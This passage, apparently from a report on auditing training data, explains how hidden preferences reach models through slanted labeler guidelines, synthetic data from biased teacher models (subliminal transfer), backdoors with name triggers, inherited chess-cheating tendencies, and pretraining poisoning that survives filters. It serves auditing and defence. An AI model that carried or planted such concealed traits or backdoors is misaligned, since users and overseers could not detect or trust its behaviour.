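Removing the examples that show an unwanted habit may not prevent it either. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* studies a harmless habit, Gemini's reluctance to believe that the year is 2026. The team trained an early version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts. The model picked up the habit when a newer Gemini model had written the answers, but mostly not when other companies' models had. Only 734 of the prompts had answers that mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with another model's removed the habit, but deleting those prompts and their answers made almost no difference.

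One explanation is that the model infers what kind of assistant would give all the answers in the file, then adopts that assistant's other habits. The evidence for this is mild, and the team says it still doesn't know which features of the data carry the habit. A model can also pick up traits from unrelated data. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a language-model reviewer found only one example to remove out of 1,200, and the unsafe behaviour still transferred, though results varied widely between runs.

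None of these experiments involved a commercial preference, so it's uncertain how far they apply to the printers. Still, they give an auditor reason to retest the model after someone has cleaned the file, and to ask which model wrote the remaining answers. If that model already favoured the company, deleting every answer about printers might not keep the preference out of the model trained on the file.

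### The four tests applied to a demonstration file

A developer has little excuse for not keeping the file of demonstrations. A million of them take up a few gigabytes, which costs almost nothing to store.

Whether a reader can tell what the file teaches depends on the value. One conversation encouraging political violence is enough to alert a reader. The printer preference is noticeable only if someone counts the examples that express it, and even counting may not reveal a value that the model picks up from flawed code or another model's outputs.

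The file alone is also not enough for an audit. It doesn't show how developers combined the datasets or how often training repeated each one, and 3,000 printer answers shown ten times have more influence than the same answers shown once. An auditor needs those settings, along with the demonstrations used for any specialist models. If a model wrote the answers, the auditor also needs that model's name and the prompt used to generate them.

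The last test is whether the developer used this file. It is easiest to pass at a fine-tuning service, where the company running the training receives the data directly from the customer. When a developer trains its own model, the auditor has only the developer's word unless something recorded the data during training.

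## Instructions to human preference labelers

Unlike a demonstration, which contains the answer someone wanted the model to give, a preference label contains only a choice between answers. The reason for the choice may lie in the labeler's instructions. Suppose a vendor adds a line to its guideline asking labelers to treat answers that recommend the favoured company as more helpful. A labeler who sees two equally good answers about printers then picks the one that names the company and records only "A", with no reference to the instruction. The reward model learns to score such answers slightly higher, and reinforcement learning makes the language model produce more of them.

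OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained on preference labels, is the best-documented case of an instruction apparently having this kind of effect. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. The finished model sometimes hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could predict this accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's size and weight. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly because they instructed labelers to reward epistemic humility, meaning openness about uncertainty. Labelers may have preferred answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned that preference. The paper calls for more study of how different instructions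 affect the labels and the model.

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a test, although its labelers were language models. The researchers had one model score answers under six different prompts, then trained a smaller model on each resulting set of preferences. The trained model's average score on a set of benchmarks ranged from 40.3 to 43.5, depending on the prompt, compared with 34.0 before this training. Most of that range came from whether the labeling model saw one answer at a time or two. Adding detailed guidelines to an otherwise similar prompt lowered the average by 0.9 points. The experiment shows that changing the labeling instructions can affect the finished model. Because the benchmarks measured skills such as coding and reasoning, it doesn't show how strongly slanted instructions would affect the model's values.

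### Whose preferences the labels record

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study," because they had written the labeling instructions and answered labelers' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

The researchers also chose labelers partly for agreeing with them. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded out of 7, with a soft cutoff of 6.

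A screening test like this can select for a preference that no guideline mentions. Suppose six of a test's 20 rankings are close choices between printers, and the answer key ranks the same company's printer first in all six. A candidate who prefers other brands but otherwise agrees with the key would score 70% and probably not get the job. An auditor could discover this only by reading the test and its key.

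Ouyang and colleagues checked whether their model suited only the labelers they had selected. Other workers from the same vendors, hired without the screening test, preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate. The researchers also divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. So the selected labelers' broad judgments of quality were not unusual. But comparing groups can't reveal a slant that came from instructions they all followed.

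Whether a slanted instruction counts as tampering depends partly on what the labelers are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a philosophical study of training on human feedback, distinguishes three possible roles:

- **Extension:** labelers answer as the designers would, in cases the designers have no time to judge themselves. The designers can overrule them freely.
- **Evidence:** labelers supply information that the designers lack, either about a fact or about what a community believes.
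- **Authority:** labelers, as a representative sample of the public, have some right to decide how the model behaves, even if the designers disagree.

Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, a model in which the labels are supposed to copy what the designers want. An instruction to favour one company's printers therefore doesn't corrupt the labels if the designers want that preference. The instruction is still tampering if the designers hide it from users, or if a vendor's supervisor adds it without the designers' knowledge.

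The evidence model is stricter. If the developer asks labelers which printer costs less to run, an instruction to favour one brand spoils the answers no matter who wrote it. Under the authority model, the instruction is like telling a jury how to vote. If the instruction were published, the labels would not count as tampered with in this report's sense, but they would still be useless as evidence or as a public decision.

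Developers don't always make clear which role they intend labelers to play. Coyne uses "misattribution" for public descriptions of labeling that don't match how it works, and warns that a company could seem to hand responsibility to its labelers while keeping most of the control. An auditor can compare a developer's public claims about its labelers with the instructions it gave them. If the developer advertises that independent reviewers chose the best answers, a guideline that names a preferred brand contradicts that claim. Coyne recommends the extension role for questions of style, where a company can reasonably impose its taste, and the authority role for political controversies.

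### Guidelines that reached the press

The best-known example of a slanted guideline comes from political controversy. Snoswell's *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* summarises what Business Insider revealed in February 2025 about xAI's instructions to its "AI tutors", the workers who reviewed Grok's answers. xAI told them to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Its onboarding documents also asked that Grok not impose an opinion confirming or denying a user's bias, and that it avoid claiming both sides of a debate have merit when they don't. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*, which also cites Business Insider, adds that xAI told reviewers to challenge Grok's answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics. Snoswell's article includes no response from xAI about the documents.

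As these accounts describe them, the instructions lean one way. They name faults that critics usually attribute to the left, and someone has to decide when only one side of a debate has merit. It is less clear that xAI concealed the slant. Elon Musk had complained publicly about "woke" AI, and Snoswell argues that his statements make it easy to trace Grok's behaviour to his beliefs. The slant was public, but outsiders learned the wording of the instructions from the press. xAI published Grok's system prompts but not these instructions, so its own disclosures showed only part of what it had asked for. Without the tutors' labels, nobody outside the company can tell how much the instructions changed Grok's answers.

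Outsiders could compare two versions of Apple's instructions. Politico obtained guidelines that about 200 workers in Barcelona, employed by the subcontractor Transperfect, used to evaluate Apple Intelligence, Apple's AI system. According to MobileSyrup (2025), the version introduced after Donald Trump returned to office called for more care with diversity programmes, elections and vaccines. 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes* lists Trump himself among the subjects affected. Apple and Transperfect denied that the policy had changed, but AppleInsider points out that they didn't deny updating the guidelines regularly. The two versions are good evidence that the wording changed, but they don't show why. A company might ask for more care to please a president or simply because a subject has become more contentious.

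### What the labeling process leaves behind

An auditor inside the company could ask for more than the guidelines, though some of the records may no longer exist.

Guideline versions are among the records most likely to survive, because vendors need them to train people. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025) describes Apple guidelines of about 170 pages for ranking answers. Version 3.1 was released on September 23, 2024, and version 3.2 on November 11. If each label is also dated, the auditor can work out which version the labeler was using.

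When training InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. They reversed the order for the final evaluations, and the instructions printed in their paper come from those evaluations. The paper explains this, but a reader who saw only the printed instructions would get the training priorities backwards.

The examples used to train labelers can contain a preference that the written guideline doesn't. Coyne notes that Ziegler and colleagues, in a 2019 project, taught labelers the task with written instructions and about 100 of the researchers' own comparisons. If the favoured printer won every close comparison in such a set, labelers could learn the preference without reading a rule about it. Companies have some reason to keep these examples, since they reuse them with new staff, but may not store them with the dataset.

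Answers to labelers' questions are much easier to lose. A researcher who replies "prefer the second one in cases like this" may influence thousands of later labels without anyone updating the guideline. A chat system keeps the reply only as long as its settings allow, and a spoken answer, like the supervisor's call in the earlier example, may leave no record.

Records of hiring and dismissal probably exist for payroll, but they may not include how each person labeled or why a manager removed them. Staff changes can be large. Business Recorder's *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators, Business Insider reports* (2025) puts one round of layoffs at 500 or more. Replacing that many people could shift the labels even if the guideline stayed the same, though the layoffs alone are not evidence of a slant. To check for a shift, an auditor would need to compare the past choices of those who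 left with the choices of those who stayed.

Developers usually keep the labels because the reward model needs them for training. The labels are much more useful if each is stored with the labeler's identity, the date and the order in which the answers appeared. The developer should also keep the labels it filters out, since a filter for "low-quality" labels could remove mostly those that went against the favoured company. Having a second person label each comparison would also help, but Ouyang and colleagues used only one labeler for most comparisons to save money.

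### Finding a slant from the labels alone

If only the labels survive, an auditor can still test for a preference by adding one term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A ≻ B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + t·d)

Here r(A) and r(B) are the quality of the answers apart from the brand. The variable d is 1 if only answer A recommends the favoured company, −1 if only answer B does, and 0 otherwise. The tilt t is how much the recommendation adds to an answer's score.

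If two answers are equally good and t is 0.4, labelers choose the one with the favoured printer about 60% of the time. In 400 such comparisons, they would choose it about 240 times, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 65%, which excludes an even split.

With a tilt of 0.1, the share is only 52.5%. The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 × 0.5/√n on either side of the observed share, where n is the number of comparisons. For that distance to be less than 2.5 percentage points, the auditor needs about 1,540 comparisons. Even then, the observed share will fall below 52.5% about half the time, and in those cases the interval will include 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting the tilt, the auditor needs about 3,140 comparisons.

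These figures apply to evenly matched answers. If one answer is two points better, labelers already choose it 88% of the time, and a tilt of 0.4 in its favour raises this only to 92%. The auditor should therefore focus on close pairs, or estimate the tilt together with the effects of accuracy, length and anything else labelers care about.

The auditor may not have enough comparisons about printers. The InstructGPT reward model was trained on about 33,000 prompts. If one in a thousand concerned printers, the auditor would have about 33 prompts. Ranking nine answers to each prompt produces 36 pairs, so the file could contain up to 1,188 comparisons about printers. But Ouyang and colleagues found that pairs from the same ranking were so closely correlated that treating them as separate examples made the reward model overfit. The auditor might detect a tilt of 0.4 in such a file but would almost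 certainly miss one of 0.1, which reinforcement learning could still amplify.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor already suspects the printer company. An auditor who tests 1,000 unrelated attributes at the 95% level should expect about 50 false alarms even if the labels have no slant. Keeping the chance of any false alarm near 5% requires a stricter threshold, which raises the number of comparisons needed for each attribute from 1,540 to about 6,600.

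### Unstable labels

A tilt in the labels doesn't prove that anyone asked for it, because labelers often contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, measured how often the same person rated two similar items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. This happened in 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM, a collection of rated chatbot answers, and in 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a prompt was.

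The PluriHarms figure somewhat overstates the problem, because many of those pairs differed in meaning as well as wording. Among the pairs that meant the same thing, about 29% of the ratings were more than 15 points apart. But differences in meaning don't explain every contradiction. One person in PRISM rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

If this instability were purely random, it would mainly make slants harder to detect. For example, if one label in five were a coin flip, a tilt of 0.4 would move an even choice to 58% instead of 60%, and the auditor would need about 2,400 comparisons instead of 1,540 to find a tilt of 0.1.

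Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' inconsistency wasn't purely random. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. Two groups of labelers with similar backgrounds and the same honest guideline could therefore produce labels that lean in different directions.

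These were ratings of single items, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. But a labeler may have no settled opinion about two similar office printers, and might choose whichever answer came first or sounded more confident. If answers recommending the favoured company's printer happened to come first or sound more confident more often, the labels would favour that company even if nobody had instructed the labelers to.

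An auditor can rule out some innocent causes by showing labelers the same pairs again in reverse order or with the brand names swapped. The auditor can also compare choices made before and after a researcher answers a question in the chat room, because labelers' ordinary inconsistency should be much the same in both periods. If the favoured company's share of close choices rises from 50% to 60% that week, the answer becomes a more likely cause. With 400 independent comparisons from before the answer and 400 from after, the auditor would have about an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size.

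That comparison is impossible if the slant was there from the start. The auditor could instead hire new labelers, give them only the written guideline, and have them judge the same pairs. If the new labelers show no preference for the company, the auditor should next look at the screening test, the training examples, and what the original labelers remember being told.

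## Prompts that generate synthetic training data

When a model writes the demonstrations, its generator prompt does the job of a labeler's guideline. The training file normally leaves that prompt out.

### Training a model to behave without its instructions

Developers have a good reason to leave the prompt out of the training data. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to be frank about what it doesn't know. If the developer put this instruction in every system prompt, the model would have to process it each time and might lose the habit whenever somebody changed the wording. In context distillation, the developer instead gives the instruction to a teacher model while it answers many thousands of questions, then deletes the instruction and trains a student, often a copy of the same model, on the questions and answers alone.

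Given an instruction s and a question x, the teacher writes an answer y with probability p(y | s, x). As with the printer brands, fine-tuning moves the student's probabilities towards the frequencies in its data. A perfectly trained student would therefore give y the same probability after seeing only x, as if the instruction were still in the prompt.

Developers can do the same with a whole personality. *Open Character Training* (2025), by Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, uses a written constitution to shape an assistant's persona. The student is meant to keep that persona when the constitution is no longer in the prompt. If the constitution contained an extra sentence about printers, the student would learn that in the same way.

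### Preferences that survive filtering

The teacher's preference could reach the student even if the developer used the teacher only for mathematics and code. In subliminal transfer, a student model picks up a trait from its teacher through data whose content is unrelated to that trait.

Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) describe the main experiment in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. The researchers gave a teacher model a system prompt saying that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and trained a student model on the rest, without the prompt. The student then picked owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* that the filter rejected between 23% and 38% of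 the number data and that each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining sequences.

Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary prose could carry a preference too. They had a model write 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, such as a description of how microscopes work. They then gave GPT-4.1 nano a system prompt telling it to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase each sentence several times, with strict instructions to preserve the meaning. Another model scored the paraphrases for faithfulness, and the researchers removed those with low scores or animal-related words. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

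Compared with a student trained on paraphrases from a teacher that had no system prompt, the dolphin-loving teacher's student chose dolphins 19.1 points more often, and the eagle-loving teacher's student chose eagles 11.1 points more often. The gains for elephants and wolves were only 2.6 and 2.1 points. Owls gained 3.6 points, but this varied so much from question to question that it could have been chance.

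The researchers then had the teachers paraphrase sentences that insulted their favourite animals, including one calling dolphins "vicious bullies". The students' preference still rose by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. Paraphrases of the same insults by a neutral teacher had no clear effect, so frequent mentions of dolphins don't explain the result. The study covers one small model and five animals that the model already tended to name, and no person rated the paraphrases for faithfulness. Even so, an auditor has reason not to treat answers that criticise the favoured printer company as proof that their teacher was neutral.

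*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant called phantom transfer, which is closer to the printer case. A teacher model with a preference for, say, the United Kingdom or Catholicism answers everyday instructions. A language model given the target preference then removes any answer that hints at it, even subtly, yet students trained on the remaining answers still acquire the preference. The filter probably just misses some hints. Later work found that readers and language models could often identify the preference from the remaining answers.

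A directive can also act through data selection alone. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, a model with a biased prompt chose which pairs to keep from an existing set of preference labels. Student models trained on those pairs acquired the bias, although the biased model hadn't written any of the text. In such a case, every answer and label on file could be genuine, and the directive would appear only in the filtering prompt.

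*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning (2026)* reports that a grading model passed a hidden trait to a student model through the scores it gave the student's own outputs. The experiment detected no transfer when the grader and student were built on different models. An auditor who has approved a rubric therefore still has reason to ask which model applied it and what else was in that model's prompt.

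### How unrelated text can carry a preference

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer the most detailed explanation so far. As a model processes text, it represents that text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to push the model's behaviour in some direction. Blank and colleagues argue that a prompt about loving owls works much like a steering vector. They estimate the vector as

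v = average over x of [h(s, x) − h(s₀, x)]

where h is the model's activations, s is the prompt about owls, s₀ is a neutral prompt, and x ranges over a set of unrelated tasks.

This vector makes the teacher model more likely to name owls, but it also slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. When a copy of the same model trains on those numbers, learning to reproduce them pushes its activations in the same direction, so its answers about animals also change.

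Several experiments support this account. When the researchers cancelled the vector inside the teacher but kept the prompt, the teacher's numbers lost nearly all their effect on students. A teacher given the vector but no prompt still passed on the trait. Undoing the corresponding shift in a trained student removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour.

The account also helps explain why some traits don't transfer. Across 16 animals, preferences tended to transfer better when the animal's vector steered the model more strongly. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the model's stated favourite, and students didn't learn those preferences. Blank and colleagues think such failures occur because the model represents the trait only weakly. If they are right, a preference for a famous printer manufacturer may be more likely to transfer than one for an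 obscure manufacturer, but nobody has tested this.

The student may also learn a different preference from the one in the teacher's prompt. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on one teacher's outputs changed a student's probability of naming each of 30 cities, animals or colours. A teacher that preferred emerald, for instance, could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. The favourite still gained the most about 25% of the time, compared with 3% if the ranking were random. But an auditor who tested a student only for the brand in the generator prompt might miss a larger shift towards a similar brand.

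### When the transfer weakens or disappears

Transfer is much stronger when teacher and student start from the same base model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model to count letters, then had it answer unrelated instructions. Training on those answers made another copy of the original model much better at counting letters. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, no better than its initial 9.8%. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training on counting raised its score to 80.9%.

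A shared base doesn't seem necessary, though. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of students on number sequences, using small models with well-documented origins. When teacher and student were the same 160-million-parameter model, 97% of students named the teacher's animal with higher probability than any control student did. Among these, the median gain was 35.3 points. When the two models had different starting weights and a different order of pretraining data, 19% of students beat every control, with a median gain of only 0.8 points. A few of them gained far more, up to 61.1 points. Having another company's model write the data should therefore reduce the risk considerably but not eliminate it.

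Whether a student shows a preference can also depend on the system prompt. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers generated by a teacher that preferred wolves, using a system prompt identifying the model as ChatGPT. In one configuration, the students named the wolf in 97.9% of answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9% under a prompt identifying the model as Qwen. An auditor who questions a student under a different system prompt from the one used in training could conclude that it has no preference.

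Nief and colleagues consider the whole effect an artefact of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights alone and training a small add-on. The add-on's rank limits how many independent directions the change to each block of weights can take. In their experiments, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks (8 for cats, 64 for eagles) and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

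Feng and colleagues attribute part of that pattern to the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. Lower ranks need larger steps. When they tuned the learning rate for each rank, transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. But more data strengthened the transfer, as long as the examples were new. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer under full fine-tuning in their 160-million-parameter model.

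The word "artefact" therefore looks too strong, although the practical point partly stands. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data (2026)* notes that demonstrations of the effect usually take tens of thousands of examples, and Feng and colleagues found that full fine-tuning needs orders of magnitude more examples than low-rank training. A developer that trains all the weights on a few thousand answers probably faces little risk. A million answers from one teacher might be enough to produce the effect, but these experiments were too small to show whether that is so.

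Transfer also fades when each model in a chain trains on the previous model's output. Vo and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model to prefer owls and had it write number sequences. They trained a fresh copy of the base model on those sequences, had that copy write the next set, and repeated this for ten generations. The original model mentioned owls in all its answers to questions about animals. That share fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth, averaged over three chains. The base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

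With the system prompt removed, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls in 180 answers. Their activations were still shifted in the owl direction on every question. But measuring this shift required the original owl-loving teachers, which an auditor looking for an unknown preference wouldn't have. The researchers chose two of the three chains because an unusually large share of the teacher's outputs passed the filter, so a typical chain might lose the preference sooner.

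### Skills, backdoors and cheating

A fondness for owls is a much simpler trait than a secret loyalty. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether student models could acquire other complex traits from unrelated data, but they didn't test loyalties.

| What the teacher could do | Comparison | Student | Teacher | What the student trained on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the outputs of a random neural network (R²) | 0.27 for a simple linear formula | 0.38 | 0.92 | 250,000 word lists and 10,000 ordinary answers |
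| Count letters | 27.3% before training | 59.8% | 95.2% | 11,000 ordinary answers |
| Answer in French if the prompt contains a female name | 0.0% with male names | 23.5% | 95.5% | 90,000 number sequences |
| Try to cheat at chess | 10.9% before training | 58.3% | nearly 100% | 100,000 number sequences |

R² is the share of the variation in the network's outputs that a model's predictions explain. The network was random, so it could not have been in any model's pretraining data. The students' success therefore suggests that subliminal transfer can teach something new as well as strengthen an existing habit.

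The French result matters most to an auditor because it is a backdoor. The number sequences contained no names and no French, so someone reading them would have found neither the trigger nor the behaviour. The student also responded to female names that the teacher hadn't trained on.

In three of the four experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens at each position. These carry much more information than the one token the teacher wrote. With text alone, the student of the random network scored an R² of 0. The backdoor did transfer through text alone, but this took 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000, and the student answered in French at most 17% of the time. Only letter counting worked with a modest amount of ordinary text. The researchers also strengthened some effects by restricting LoRA to certain parts of the model, which they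 acknowledge is not standard practice.

Training on a teacher's probabilities is realistic, however, and it creates a gap in the records. Tang and colleagues tested a version in which the student writes all the text and the teacher supplies only probabilities. A few hundred passages, each used many times, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 did. An auditor who asked for the training text would receive the student's own writing. The teacher's influence would be in the probabilities, which the developer might never have saved.

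### Finding an unknown trait with STIFLE

Most proposed defences require knowing the trait. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of inoculation prompting, which puts the teacher's prompt back into the training examples and so can't be used if that prompt has been lost. They propose STIFLE, which doesn't need the prompt or a guess about the trait. It assumes that a teacher's trait should affect everything it writes in much the same way, while the skills a student learns differ from task to task.

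1. Collect m datasets that one teacher wrote for different tasks, such as code, number sequences and news summaries.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same base model on each dataset. Subtract the base model's weights from the result to get the weight change Δⱼ for dataset j.
3. Average the changes: Δ̄ = (1/m) Σ Δⱼ. Much of what is peculiar to a single task cancels out, but the average may still consist mostly of useful skills.
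4. Calculate how the changes vary around their average: S = (1/m) Σ (Δⱼ − Δ̄)(Δⱼ − Δ̄)ᵀ. The matrix S has large entries for directions in which the datasets disagree.
5. Divide out that variation and scale the result to length 1:

û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

The vector û is the estimated direction of the trait in the space of weights.

To see why the division helps, suppose a model has only two weights, the first carrying the trait and the second a skill. Four datasets change the first weight by 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1, and the second by 2, 2, 10 and 10. The average change is (1, 6), which points mostly towards the skill. The variances are 0.01 and 16, and the two weights vary independently, so applying S⁻¹ divides each average by its variance. The result is (100, 0.375), which points almost entirely towards the trait.

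A real model has billions of weights and an auditor has perhaps ten datasets, so S has no ordinary inverse. Egan and colleagues invert it only within the small space that the weight changes span, which makes the calculation cheap. They prove that û lies close to the trait under three assumptions:

- Every dataset pushes the student towards the trait, and does so much more consistently than it teaches any skill.
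- The strength of the trait in a dataset is unrelated to how much of any skill the dataset teaches.
- The tasks differ enough for their peculiarities to cancel out.

The formula returns a direction whether or not there is a trait to find, so someone has to interpret it. Egan and colleagues did this by changing a fine-tuned model's weights along û by increasing amounts. A small change suppressed the preference without harming the model's performance on its task. A much larger change revealed the trait to anyone reading the model's answers, because the model mentioned the animal even when asked about unrelated topics, such as the capital of France. Even larger changes produced nonsense.

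The test covered ten tasks with 10,000 examples each. The researchers always estimated the direction from nine tasks and tried it on the tenth. All the traits were animal preferences, and the only model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rank-8 LoRA. The teacher had the same system prompt for every task, which made the first assumption easy to satisfy.

Egan and colleagues argue that a trait that transfers inconsistently isn't much of a threat, because the student won't show it reliably. That seems wrong for backdoors, which can do harm even if they appear in only one situation. Egan and colleagues leave such conditional traits to future work, but the French experiment suggests that these traits can transfer. The printer preference is also mildly conditional, since it applies only when the choice is close.

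STIFLE would be most useful when the trait is in the teacher's own weights, or when the generator prompt is gone but several datasets generated with it survive. An auditor who has the prompt can read it instead.

### Which records to ask for

The first record to keep is the exact generator prompt that the teacher received. Developers often assemble prompts with code, filling a template with a topic, a persona or a few example answers. A saved template may look harmless if the directive was in the text that the code inserted. Storing the complete prompt beside each output avoids this problem and takes little effort. The developer should also keep the system prompt that the student saw during training, because the wolf experiment shows that a preference may appear only under that prompt.

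The developer should also record the teacher's exact checkpoint, because companies change the model behind a product name. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where synthetic data came from and testing the teacher directly for unwanted traits, but the developer can run those tests only if it has kept the teacher. The record should also list the models that wrote the teacher's own training data, because a preference for owls lasted through ten generations of models. If the student trained on the teacher's probabilities, the developer needs to save those too, or keep enough information to recalculate them.

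Filters and the outputs they reject are useful evidence, but they are easy to overlook because a developer has no further use for them. In experiments by Vo and colleagues, eight of the teacher models had the same training apart from the random seed, and all eight mentioned owls in every answer about animals. Yet the share of their number sequences that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In two teachers trained with larger add-ons, owls appeared in 72% and 83% of the outputs that were supposed to contain only numbers. The filter removed most of those outputs, so an auditor with only the filtered file would have missed the plainest evidence of the trait.

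With the checkpoint, an auditor can also check whether the declared prompt is the real one. Suppose the developer declares prompt s₁ and the auditor suspects that the teacher actually worked under s₂, which has an extra line about printers. For each output y, the auditor calculates

D = ln p(y | s₁, x) − ln p(y | s₂, x)

using the teacher's checkpoint and the original sampling settings. If the teacher really worked under s₁, the average of D over many outputs can't fall below zero except by chance, because on average a model's outputs are at least as probable under the prompt that produced them as under any other. A clearly negative average would show that the declared prompt is false or incomplete. The difference per answer may be tiny when the subject isn't printers, but a synthetic dataset offers a great many answers to average.

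This check needs a suspected prompt to compare, which a search may be able to supply. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities (2026)* cites work by Hu and colleagues that recovered a teacher's trait from its outputs by optimising a prompt. The check also needs the discarded outputs. If a filter removed the answers most typical of s₂, the rest could fit s₁ better even though the teacher was never given s₁. If it removed answers typical of s₁, an honest developer could fail the check.

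## Pretraining data

Millions of people wrote most pretraining text for their own reasons, without a generator prompt. The developer only decided which text to keep and how often to use it. An auditor therefore has an enormous amount of text to examine and a fairly small set of decisions about it.

### How developers build a corpus

A web corpus starts with a crawler, a program that visits pages and saves copies. Many developers use Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit of propaganda in that archive by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), reports that each monthly release contains roughly 2 billion items. Developers get books, computer code and reference works from other sources.

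Software then strips menus and other clutter from the web pages and removes duplicates. Simple rules reject pages that are too short or repetitive, and a language filter keeps pages in the languages the developer wants. A quality filter, usually a small trained model, scores each page and rejects those below a threshold. Some developers also have a language model rewrite some of the remaining text.

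Finally, the developer sets mixing weights, which fix the share of training tokens that each source supplies. If a source contains n tokens and supplies a share w of a training run of T tokens, the model trains on it wT/n times. In a 10-trillion-token run, the model would train on a billion tokens of product reviews ten times at a weight of 0.1% and thirty times at 0.3%.

Outsiders can influence the pretraining data by publishing text that may pass the filters, but an insider can do it without writing any text, by changing a filter or the sampling weight of a source.

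Early research on how outsiders could tamper with pretraining data focused on Wikipedia, which nearly every developer uses and anyone can edit. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an outsider could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia in the copies that developers download. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, an openly documented model, so an outsider could have altered about 0.27% of that data.

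The rest of the web is much larger, but developers filter it more heavily. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much planted text would survive the filters used to build Dolma 3, a public corpus. The researchers replaced readers' comments with invented ones in saved copies of pages and posted nothing on live websites.

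| Condition | Share that meets it |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes the simple rules | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

These multiply to about 0.13%, so an outsider who wanted 250 documents in the corpus would have to try about 190,000 pages. The real number is probably higher, because some sites with comment sections block automated posts, and a company's private filters may be stricter than Dolma's.

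### 250 documents and a trigger phrase

The figure of 250 comes from the gibberish experiment by Souly and colleagues, who trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, up to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The other 36, all in the two smaller sizes, were trained on about 10 or 40. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through each corpus. Each planted document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that was 0.0035% of the smallest model's corpus and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

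The researchers measured the damage by perplexity. If a model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

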